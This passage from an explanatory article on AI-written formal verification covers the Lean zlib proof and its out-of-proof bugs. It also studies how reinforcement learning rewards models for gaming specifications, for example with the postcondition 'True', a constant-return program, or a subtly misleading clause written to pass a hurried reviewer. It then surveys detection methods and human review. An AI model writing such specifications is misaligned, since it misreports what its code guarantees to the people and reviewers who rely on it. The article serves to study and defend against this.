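    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :  -- if the data is under 1 GiB,
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle                 -- then decompressing
      (ZlibEncode.compress data level)          -- the compressed data
      = .ok data                                -- succeeds and returns the original
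```

De Moura explains that the size limit, which is unrelated to compression, bounds a step counter that Claude had used in the proof, and that a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. A version that Lean presented in June replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller chooses. This maximum is useful in itself because a tiny malicious file can expand until it fills a computer's memory.

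The theorem alone does not require any compression. If both functions return their input unchanged, decompressing the "compressed" data gives back the original, and the proof is trivial. A specification of zlib also needs at least three other requirements:

- The compressed data must follow the zlib format, so that other programs can read it.
- The decompressor must be able to read data that other programs have compressed.
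- The compressed data should usually be smaller than the original.

The project relied on zlib's existing test suite for compatibility. A program that returned its input unchanged would fail those tests, so it is ordinary testing that rules out the trivial program.

To prove compatibility, someone would have to state the format formally. Senjak (2018) did this for Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses, and also proved that a compressor and decompressor were inverses. No proof could show that the formal version matched the English standard, so Senjak tested it on a collection of files. Project Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* describes gaps that a programmer found while writing a decompressor from the standard alone. Anyone who formalizes the standard has to decide what should happen in those cases.

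Even a program that follows the format need not save any space, since the standard by Deutsch, in *DEFLATE specification v1.3 (HTML)*, allows blocks of uncompressed data. Nor can the specification simply require the output to be smaller every time. There are 256ⁿ possible files of n bytes, and the number of shorter files is

> 1 + 256 + 256² + … + 256ⁿ⁻¹ = (256ⁿ − 1) / 255.

Different files must have different compressed versions, or the decompressor could not recover both. So a compressor can shorten fewer than 1 in 255 n-byte files. Compression is useful because the files people want to compress, such as text, are among those few. Which files people want to compress depends on what they use computers for, so a specification can only approximate the requirement that these files get shorter, for example by setting a compression target for a sample of typical files.

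### Bugs outside the proof

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the Lean version of zlib in April 2026. The tester deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know that the code was verified. Claude then attacked the program by fuzzing, which means running it on a huge number of altered inputs. After about 105 million runs, it had found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

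One bug was in the ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything. The reader used the size that the archive listed for its compressed contents without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents crashed the program by making it request more memory than the computer had.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. It kept this total as a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 when it reaches 2⁶⁴. An archive could claim a size of n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, and then

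> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime reserved 23 bytes, but the program could then write far more of the file into that space. Attackers can often exploit such an overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. A proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime executes the program correctly, so no theorem about zlib could have revealed the bug.

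Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. This is good evidence that the code is robust, but weaker evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code that has no proofs. Tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler, showed a similar pattern in 2011, finding bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

De Moura's long-term answer is to rebuild the most important software in verified layers. He argues that if every component is proved against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. This requires each component to guarantee everything the next one assumes. Here, the runtime assumed that the size it received would be reasonable, but the archive reader guaranteed nothing about it.

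A system built from correct components can also be harmful if nobody has specified how the whole should behave. CC gives an example from Ethereum, a blockchain that runs financial programs. Proving that Ethereum's addition instruction adds correctly does not prevent a flash loan attack, in which someone borrows a large sum, uses it to exploit a flaw in another program, and repays it, all within a single transaction.

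The zlib proof at least applies to the Lean program that people can run. When software stays in another language, an AI system often writes a separate formal model of it, and the proof applies only to the model. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a data store that uses a method called Raft to keep several copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real software.

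### Cheap proofs and the work that remains

De Moura expects verification to become practical for more software as proofs become easier to produce. He writes that certifying software for aircraft or medical devices, which now takes years, could take weeks. In his view, a specification is easier to write than an optimized program, and sometimes a simple, slow program can serve as the specification. Kleppmann also thinks it would be progress if the difficulty moved from writing the proof to writing the specification.

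Tolmach and Klaus agree that human judgment has moved to specification, but they describe specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, and de Moura leads the development of Lean, so each side has an interest in what it emphasizes. The two sides disagree mainly about how much work is left, which depends heavily on the software. Zlib has a public standard and an obvious property to prove, and de Moura acknowledges that it is simpler than a database or a distributed system. Most software has no comparable standard, so its developers would have to write one before they could benefit from easier proofs.

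An AI-written formal model can help find bugs before it is good enough to prove a program correct. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software toolkits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. A developer can confirm each of these bugs in the real program, so it matters little if the formal model was inaccurate. Showing that no bugs remain is much harder because it requires an accurate model and a specification that covers everything the developers want.

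## Specifications as a target for reward hacking

Most of the faulty specifications described so far came from mistakes. Training can make them more common, because a model rewarded for every verified program also earns that reward when the specification is easy to satisfy. Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward.

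### The incentive when a verifier gives the reward

Let S be a specification and I a program, or implementation. The simplest reward is

> R(S, I) = 1 if the verifier accepts a proof that I meets S, and 0 otherwise.

Nothing in this formula refers to what anyone wanted. Suppose a teacher wants a program that takes a nonempty list of exam marks between 0 and 100 and returns the highest mark, m. In Lean, a faithful postcondition has two parts:

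```
(∀ x ∈ marks, x ≤ m)    -- no mark is above m,
  ∧ m ∈ marks           -- and m is one of the marks
```

If the model writes both the specification S and the implementation I, it can choose the postcondition `True` and a program that always returns 0. The proof takes one step, and the model gets the reward every time. With an honest specification, the model gets the reward only if it also writes a correct program and finds a proof.

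If a person fixes S but forgets the second part, the model can't change S but can still exploit the omission. A program that always returns 100 meets the specification without reading the list, because no mark is above 100.

If the model writes S and a person has to approve it, `True` probably won't pass. This version might:

```
(∀ x ∈ marks, x ≤ m)
  ∧ (∃ x, x ∈ marks → x = m)
```

The arrow in the second part means "if … then", so the second part requires only that there is a number x that equals m if x is in the list. A hurried reader could take it to mean that some mark equals m. Choosing x = m makes the second part true whether or not m is in the list, so the program that always returns 100 passes again.

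A model can also earn the reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier, but these incentives exist even when the verifier is perfect.

Most of the training experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The model makes several attempts at one task. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose that two of eight attempts use the postcondition `True` and verify, while six use the faithful one and only one of those verifies. The average reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so

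> advantage of a verified attempt ≈ (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ 1.29
>
> advantage of a failed attempt ≈ (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77
>
> average for the six faithful attempts ≈ (1.29 − 5 × 0.77) / 6 ≈ −0.43.

Training therefore favours the specification `True` and, on average, discourages the faithful one. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a model that is rewarded for accidentally writing a weak specification will write more of them.

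### When the model writes the specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to add specifications to finished programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers measured how often a specification verified and how often it was at least as strong as a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A specification counted as at least as strong if it allowed all the inputs that the reference allowed and guaranteed at least as much about the output.

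| Model size | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Before reinforcement learning | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Reward for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Reward for verifying and matching the reference | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Reward for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% |
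| 14 billion | Reward for verifying and matching the reference | 85.9% | 55.3% |

For the larger model, rewarding verification alone raised the verification rate by 29.7 percentage points but raised the share that matched the reference by only 3.1 points. This gap is the clearest evidence that optimization pressure produces weak specifications.

Some results were absurd. One specification for a board-game program guaranteed that "abc" equals "abc". Others were relevant but omitted the main requirement. For a program that finds the square marked "p" in an n × n grid, a model rewarded only for passing verification wrote a specification guaranteeing that each coordinate was at least −1 and less than n. A model trained with the reference check wrote one guaranteeing that the square was marked "p" if neither coordinate was −1, and that the grid contained no "p" if both were. Yan and colleagues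 present this second specification as strictly stronger than the reference. But as printed, neither condition applies when exactly one coordinate is −1, so a program that always returns (−1, 0) would satisfy it.

They also analyzed 115 failures by a 3-billion-parameter model. They classified 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial, and concluded that the main problem was task difficulty rather than cheating. That conclusion is fair for this model, but the model's training had already included the reference check, which discourages trivial specifications. The sample therefore provides little evidence of what happens without that check. Some of the 60 weak specifications failed for technical reasons, such as code that the comparison could not parse.

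Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, found a milder effect. They ran each program, replaced its outputs with wrong ones, and counted how many wrong outputs the specification rejected. Specifications from a 1.5-billion-parameter model rejected 17.8% before reinforcement learning, 19.1% after training without a reward for rejecting wrong outputs, and 22.2% after training with that reward. In this experiment, verifier feedback made specifications slightly stronger on average, but less so than a reward that measured their strength.

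### When a person fixes the specification

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs for specifications it was not allowed to change. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for a program that only compiled, and 0 for any attempt to alter the specification. On 265 tasks held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

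Tan then read the outputs for five of those tasks and found that the model had met some of the specifications without working out the answer. The specification for a task called "Cowbell Packing" required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a function that computed the answer, so the model called that function. Tan counts both as specification hacking, but only the first gives the user a wrong program. The second program is correct, but it makes it harder to measure how well the model can program.

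Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the improvement was hollow. But even a small share of weak specifications can account for most of the rewards. Let w be the share of tasks with a weak specification that the model always exploits, and p its success rate on the rest. Then

> share of rewards that come from weak specifications = w / (w + (1 − w)p).

Tan's tasks came from the collection by Bursuc and colleagues, who judged roughly 9% of the specifications in a small sample too weak. If 9% of all the specifications are too weak and the model exploits every one of them, they provide 17% of the rewards when the model solves half of the other tasks, but 83% when it solves only 2%. The problem is therefore worst on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly.

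### Models that did not game the task

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems written in English, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms, state the conclusion, and try to prove or disprove it. They could easily cheat, because adding a convenient axiom would let them prove any conclusion.

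When one model did all of this in a single response, there was no sign of systematic gaming. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and 94% to 98% of the definite answers were correct. Even when prompts asked for a proof of a particular answer, and in some cases also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the models tended to report failure rather than force a proof.

In another version, one stage wrote the axioms and a later stage had to prove the conclusion without changing them. This changed where the unfaithfulness occurred but did not eliminate it. GPT-5 sometimes added axioms during the proof, which a comparison of the two stages could detect. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage, which the comparison would miss because the two stages then agreed.

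In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the last Olympics, which made the proof trivial. Its answer matched the answer key, so neither the proof nor the score revealed the mistake.

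These results are evidence against the idea that models game specifications whenever they can. They are weaker evidence about training, because the experiment gave the models no reward for a proof and let them answer "uncertain". Both models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the AI judge that looked for unfaithful translations missed some.

A training experiment also gives some reassurance. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write each postcondition in a specification both as a logical statement and as code that can run on test cases. The tests ran only the code, so a model could have neglected the logical statement, although AI judges did read it. The two forms provably agreed in 99.2% of the accepted outputs.

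### Why honest errors and gaming look the same

Honest errors would happen just as often if a successful proof earned nothing, whereas gaming happens because a weak specification makes the reward easier to get. The certificate contains the specification S, the implementation I and a proof, but no record of why the model chose S. A student who confuses → with ∧ and a model that has learned that the same mistake earns reward would write the same postcondition for the exam marks, and the kernel would accept the same proof.

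Researchers need many outputs to tell honest specification errors from gaming. They can check whether weak specifications become more common when models are rewarded for passing verification, as happened in *Re:Form*, or when the honest proof becomes harder. The distinction doesn't matter to someone relying on a particular program, but it helps predict how better models will behave. Honest errors should become rarer as models improve, whereas gaming could become harder to spot.

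### Defences and what they miss

One defence is to fix S before the search for a proof begins and reject any submission that changes it, as Comparator does in Lean. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, built such a check into training and chose the rewards so that changing S never pays:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
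| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Verified, but specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes something it should have proved | −2 or less |

Their largest model went from verifying 66.1% of held-out programming tasks in a standard Dafny collection to 93.5%, but this check doesn't show whether the original specification was any good. In another experiment, the model also had to repair a real software project, and hidden tests graded the repair. After training, 88.1% of the proofs succeeded and 72.5% of the repairs passed. Weak specifications may not explain the whole gap, because the proofs were about a separate model of the software rather than the repair itself.

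Separating the author of the specification from the prover removes the author's reason to make S easy, as long as the author's reward doesn't depend on whether the proof succeeds. *AuXSpec* also locks each part of a specification once it passes, so later repairs can't weaken it. But separation doesn't prevent misunderstandings. When experts reviewed 300 problems that had passed the tests and the AI judges, they found errors in 21. In nine cases, both forms of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding.

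The pressure can also return if a developer keeps only the specifications a prover can prove, because weak ones are easier to prove. Still, a good specification from a separate source is useful. *SWE-Proof (2026)* reports that giving AI agents a correct specification raised the share of software issues they resolved from 85.0% to 96.2%, while specifications the agents wrote themselves did not help.

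Penalties deal with the crudest cases. In the reward that Huang and colleagues designed, a specification that verifies but rejects no wrong outputs would earn 0.5, while a strong specification whose proof fails would earn only 0.2. They therefore give zero to trivial specifications such as `true`. A rule that looks for particular wording can miss equivalents such as "abc" equals "abc", which is also always true.

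Rewarding specifications for rejecting wrong outputs is more general, but a specification that rejected every output, including the right one, would get a perfect score. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verifying, the specifications from their 1.5-billion-parameter model rejected 29.4% of the wrong outputs, but fewer of them verified than before reinforcement learning.

Checking a specification against a reference is unreliable when the reference is incomplete. In one example, a program reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference required only that the item exist if the program answers yes, so a program that always answers no would pass. A model trained against references added a condition about the first item in the list and received full credit. Its specification rejected five of eight wrong outputs, while the reference rejected two. A model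 trained on the tests found the complete condition, and its specification rejected all eight. But the tests treat whatever the program does as correct, so they also reward specifications that copy a bug.

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, require both that a program verify against the model's own specification and that the specification cover every item on a hidden list of requirements. People have to curate the list for each task, so the method works for a benchmark but saves little labour on a new project.

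### The reviewer as a rater

Most new tasks have no reference specification, so a reviewer has to approve the one the AI system wrote. The model earns the reward if the reviewer approves S and the verifier accepts I. Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of faithful specifications and the model can complete 40% of the proofs they require. A faithful attempt then earns 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 on average. A misleading specification with a trivial proof earns the reward whenever the reviewer approves it, so a faithful attempt earns more on average only if the reviewer rejects more than 62% of misleading specifications. If the model can complete only 5% of the proofs for faithful specifications, the reviewer has to reject more than 95% of misleading ones. Reviewers therefore have to be most reliable on the hardest tasks, where people most want an AI system's help.

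The raters in RLHF are in much the same position, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues showed that training can produce models that mislead them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF (2025)* describes other examples of reward hacking, such as answers that are too long or too cautious. The equivalent in a specification might be a long list of true but irrelevant guarantees, or a reassuring name for a definition that means something else. None of the training experiments above rewarded a model for a person's approval of a specification, so we don't know how strong this effect would be.

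The reviewer has some advantages over an RLHF rater. The reviewer only has to judge the specification, which has an exact meaning that others can examine and test. One careful review can also cover every program written to the same specification, whereas each RLHF rating covers a single output. This second advantage disappears if the model writes a new specification for every task.

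## Methods for checking a specification

Reviewers of AI-written specifications have to reject nearly all the misleading ones, or a model can get more reward by writing misleading specifications than by doing the task. Several tools now help reviewers catch them. Each tool compares the specification with something different and misses a particular kind of error.

### Translating the specification back into English

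The obvious way to use a language model as a checker is to show it the request and the specification and ask whether they agree. But a model that has just read "sort a list" expects the specification to describe sorting, as Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck*. Their tool, also called claimcheck, uses back-translation to keep the two texts apart:

1. One model receives only the formal text and describes in English what it guarantees.
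2. A second model receives that description and the request, but not the formal text. It decides whether they express the same guarantee and names any discrepancy.

In one test, the request was to remove the front element from an array a and return the resulting array c. The Dafny specification was:

```
requires a.Length > 0                  // if a is not empty,
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]    // then c equals this slice of a
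```

Dafny counts positions from 0 and excludes the position written after the two dots, so the slice stops before the last element. For the array [7, 8, 9], the specification requires [7, 8], but the request was for [8, 9]. The first model wrote that c contains all the elements except the last. The second model only had to detect that one sentence mentions the front and the other mentions the end.

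Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and a formal text in Lean, Isabelle, Rocq or Dafny. Some of the pairs contain a planted error. Nearly a third contain a harmless rewrite, such as a double negation, so a judge can't score well just by noticing edits. The score, macro recall, is the average of the percentage of faithful texts accepted and the percentage of unfaithful texts rejected, so random guessing would score 50.

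| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, but the judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. In Lean, back-translation rejected 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 95.9% for the single call with the list. A reviewer with too little time may accept more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms, but that is the wrong trade for a medical device.

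Back-translation's advantage also depends on a weak judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, it raised the Lean score from 54.7 to 82.2. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, it scored within a point of the single call with the list in every language. In these comparisons the judge also saw the formal text, which had lowered the original judge's score by a few points. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with DeepSeek-V3 in which back-translation did clearly worse than direct judging on errors that models had made themselves. Planted errors are often cruder, and in Isabelle and Rocq most negate the whole statement.

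Back-translation misses an error when the English description leaves it out. For example, a faulty definition in Formal Conjectures required infinitely many coefficients of a polynomial to be odd. A natural description of that definition is "all coefficients are odd", which is exactly what the author meant.

### Finding a second program that also passes

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, check a specification without looking at the request at all. They ask whether the specification settles what the program must return. They call it strong if every valid input has exactly one permitted output, and weak if some valid input has more than one. With precondition P and postcondition Q, a strong specification satisfies

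> for every x such that P(x) holds, there is exactly one y such that Q(x, y) holds.

A machine can check whether a specification is weak in this sense because the definition does not depend on what the author would reject. DafnyCert takes a verified program and its specification and tries to produce a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny.

A certificate of weakness consists of a second program that meets the same specification and a valid input on which the two programs disagree. One program in the dataset receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take. It computes how few rungs someone must add so that the climber can reach the top. The specification says only that the result is not negative:

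```
ensures result >= 0
```

DafnyCert replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, which Dafny also verified. It then ran both programs on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0, so the specification is weak.

To find such programs, the tool makes many small changes to the original, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on generated inputs. The crudest change, replacing the program with one that returns default values, was the most effective and exposed 68.7% of the weak specifications in a sample of 431.

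To certify that a specification is strong, DafnyCert calls the program twice on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the two outputs are equal. The proof can use only the specification, not the code. If it succeeds, all programs that meet the specification give the same output for any valid input. One specification that passed describes adding neighbouring numbers in a list, so that [1, 4, 6] becomes [5, 10]. It fixes both the length of the output and every number in it.

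The tool settled 3,570 of 3,910 programs (91.3%) automatically. Silva and colleagues finished four by hand and gave the other 336 to a Claude agent, which completed them for about $90. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the same validator checks every certificate. The results also show that people's labels can be unreliable. Human annotators had judged whether the specification captured the task for 218 of the programs, and 19 of those they labelled strong turned out to be weak.

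A strong specification can still be wrong. The faulty specification for removing the front element is strong because it permits exactly one result for every nonempty array, but that result removes the last element instead. Silva and colleagues found a real case among the human-labelled programs, where the specification allowed only one behaviour and that behaviour did not match the task.

A specification can also be weak, in that it allows two correct programs to give different outputs, and still be what its author wanted. Someone who sorts payroll records by surname, for example, may not care about the order of records with the same surname. The certificate then shows a difference between two programs, and a person has to recognize that it doesn't matter.

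The same idea works for mathematics problems that have one correct answer. If provers can establish a formal statement with two different answers filled in, the statement can't be faithful to the problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this to screen statements that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for 626 problems, and flagged 1.8% of them.

### Test lemmas and attempted disproof

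Most theorems don't compute an output, so mathematicians test a new definition by proving test lemmas, which are small theorems about it that they already know should hold. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 "API" statements, which establish basic facts about a definition for others to reuse. The two kinds together make up 36.4% of the collection, and contributors have proved about 98% of them.

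One corrected error in the collection shows what a test lemma can do. A group with a finite set of generators has polynomial growth if there are constants C and d such that combining at most n generators gives at most C · nᵈ different elements. The first Lean version of this definition required the bound for every natural number n, including 0.

At n = 0 no generators are combined, so the only reachable element is the identity and the count is 1. The bound C · 0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, so d must be 0. The bound is then the constant C for every n, which only finite groups can meet. The definition therefore excluded every infinite group, including the integers. The integers should qualify, because with 1 and −1 as generators the count is 2n + 1, which is at most 3n for every n above 0.

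A test lemma stating that the integers have polynomial growth would have been impossible to prove, and the failure would have led its author to the missing condition n > 0, even though the lemma doesn't mention n = 0. A test can expose a mistake that nobody had thought of, as long as it uses an example that the mistake affects.

The maintainers also use AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove the collection's statements, and people inspect whatever it settles. They report that this mainly turns up misformalizations. For example, AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős Problem 918, which concerns colouring infinite graphs. The draft required certain parts of the graph to need exactly ℵ₀ colours, the smallest infinite number. Erdős and Hajnal had written "at most ℵ₀" in a 1968 paper, but a later version of the question dropped "at most". An unexpectedly easy solution can therefore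 reveal an error in the source itself, which would be missed by comparing the formal statement with that source.

Trying to disprove a statement finds only errors that make it false. *Ground False* audited ProofNet and found that about half of the unfaithful statements had such errors. The method can also miss false statements. AlphaProof disproved none of 100 non-open statements from Formal Conjectures in ten runs, although an audit found that four of them were unprovable as written.

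### Combined audits

Since these methods miss different errors, it makes sense to combine them. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, run four checks on published AI proofs in Lean:

- an inspection of the axioms each proof uses
- a search for banned tactics
- an attempt to find a counterexample to the statement
- a score for how well the statement matches the English problem.

An audit covered all 635 proofs released for two AI provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. Every proof passed the axiom check, although 11 relied on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel and would fail a stricter version of the check. But according to the matching score, 15.2% of the statements were misaligned among DeepSeek's items from the test half of miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems.

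That is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate experts had found on the benchmark. The score may not have flagged the same statements as the experts, because it measures how similar two texts are and could easily miss a single changed symbol. The audit's finding was clearer for a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, whose "released proofs" for miniF2F were the benchmark's own statements with `sorry` in place of a proof.

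*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) introduces provability fingerprinting, which checks a formal statement by testing what it implies and what implies it. A language model reads the English theorem, writes related statements called probes, and predicts how each one relates to the theorem. Software translates the probes into Lean and tries to prove that the formal statement implies each probe, or that the probe implies the formal statement. Too many results that differ from the predictions suggest that the formal statement is unfaithful to the theorem.

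Their example is the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function f on a nonempty, closed and bounded set of real numbers has a maximum. These two versions differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

> faithful: there is an x in the set such that, for every y in the set, f(y) ≤ f(x)
>
> unfaithful: for every y in the set, there is an x in the set such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

The second version is trivial, because x can be y itself. A useful probe would be the statement that f never exceeds some fixed number. The faithful version implies this in one step, since f(x) is such a number, but the unfaithful version doesn't help prove it.

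The benchmark contains 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, more than half with planted errors. At a false-alarm rate of about 3% for each method, fingerprinting caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, a single model judge caught 63.3%, and back-translation caught 58.9%. The comparison favors fingerprinting, because the model writes the probes to expose the same four kinds of error that the benchmark contains. However, on 384 AI-written statements with natural errors, fingerprinting's verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other.

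A deeper difficulty is that any two theorems logically imply each other, because a proof of the second need not use the first. A good enough prover could prove from scratch that f is bounded, so even the trivial version would "imply" the probe. Fingerprinting can tell true statements apart only because each attempt stops after 30 seconds and uses fairly simple tactics. As provers improve, more true statements will look equivalent unless someone restricts what the prover may use.

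Mohammad and Sheikh also report an error that the fingerprint missed. In the English theorem, a structure-preserving map between groups never sends two elements to the same element if it sends only the identity to the identity. The formal version used monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses, and this makes it false. For example, the map that sends each pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A separate comparison of the types involved caught the change, but Mohammad and Sheikh treat it as a difference of convention.

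### How well people read specifications

Whatever a tool flags or accepts, a person usually makes the final decision. This assumes that people can read a formal specification and tell whether it is right, which researchers have rarely tested. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that called temporal logic specifications interpretable or transparent, and none had tried them on anyone except its own authors.

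In one experiment, 62 people, 13 of whom rated themselves familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag. Each position came with a specification for the robots' movements, and participants judged whether every plan that met the specification would win. They chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time on average.

Participants also leaned towards approval, and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed a losing plan. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The task was harder than most reviews because participants had to imagine every possible plan, so the 45% is weak evidence of how well an expert would read a sorting specification. The bias towards approval is more worrying because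 it has since appeared on an easier task.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written postconditions. About two thirds of the participants were professional developers. Participants recognized 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Programming experience did not predict who did well.

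The largest gap came from a function that returns the items two lists have in common, in order and without repeats. The incorrect postcondition, where `ret` is the function's result, was:

```
ret == sorted([value for value in l1
               if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The expression on the right keeps both 1s from the first list, giving [1, 1], so the postcondition rejects the correct answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this postcondition called it incorrect, while 92% recognized a correct postcondition for the same function.

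English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out part of the postcondition, programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with none. Back-translation could therefore mislead a human reviewer as well as a model if the description leaves out a detail. However, these programmers saw the code and the explanation together, while the judge in claimcheck did best when it saw only the description. Neither experiment tested showing only the description to people reading requests.

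The incorrect postconditions in this experiment all rejected some right answer, so running the function or attempting a proof would have exposed them. A proof can still succeed when a postcondition accepts wrong answers, so reviewers are most needed to catch that error. People seem to be poor at noticing it, since participants' ratings of how completely each postcondition described the function had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of bugs the postcondition could catch.

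Participants spent about two minutes on each question, and a Mathlib reviewer would take longer. Still, Kaufman and colleagues give good reason to distrust studies that only ask for impressions. In *SpecSyn* (2026), readers rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but their ratings don't show whether they would have noticed a mistake. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a better test, which includes a deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory, but it has not been run yet.

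### The regress argument

A sceptic could say that checking a specification only moves the problem to whatever it is checked against. Back-translation compares a specification with a request, test lemmas compare it with examples, and fingerprinting compares it with probes. The request, examples and probes might also fail to express what the author wanted, and checking them would take yet another expression of the author's intent, which could be wrong too. DafnyCert avoids such a comparison only because it doesn't check whether the specification matches what the author wanted.

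The mathematics behind fingerprinting has the same problem. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that two statements with matching fingerprints are equivalent, but their proof assumes that a formal version of the intended statement is already among the probes. Anyone who knew which probe that was could use it as the specification.

The sceptic is right that no method certifies intent. But comparing two fallible expressions can still make an error much less likely, because an error escapes only if both are wrong in the same way. Suppose a specification and a set of examples each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently, and that two wrong ones happen to agree a fifth of the time. If the comparison itself is reliable, then

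> both right: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
>
> both wrong and in agreement: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002
>
> share of agreeing pairs that are wrong: 0.002 / (0.81 + 0.002) ≈ 0.25%.

Agreement has cut the chance of error from 10% to a quarter of a percent, although neither expression was certain.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that in 2% of cases both expressions contain the same mistake, and that the rest behave as before. Then

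> share of agreeing pairs that are wrong: (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.002) / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.812) ≈ 2.7%.

Nearly all of the remaining errors now appear in both expressions. Comparing them with a third expression that contains the same mistake would not reduce these errors, however careful the comparison.

A description and its specification most easily share mistakes when one model writes both. If the model summarizes a customer's wishes as "return a number of rungs that is not negative" and then formalizes its own summary, the two will match perfectly. The collection from which Amster and colleagues took their Dafny programs includes 60 cases in which somebody had weakened the description and the specification together. They left these out of their benchmark because the two texts often still agree. People share mistakes too, for instance when two experts rely on the same misprinted question.

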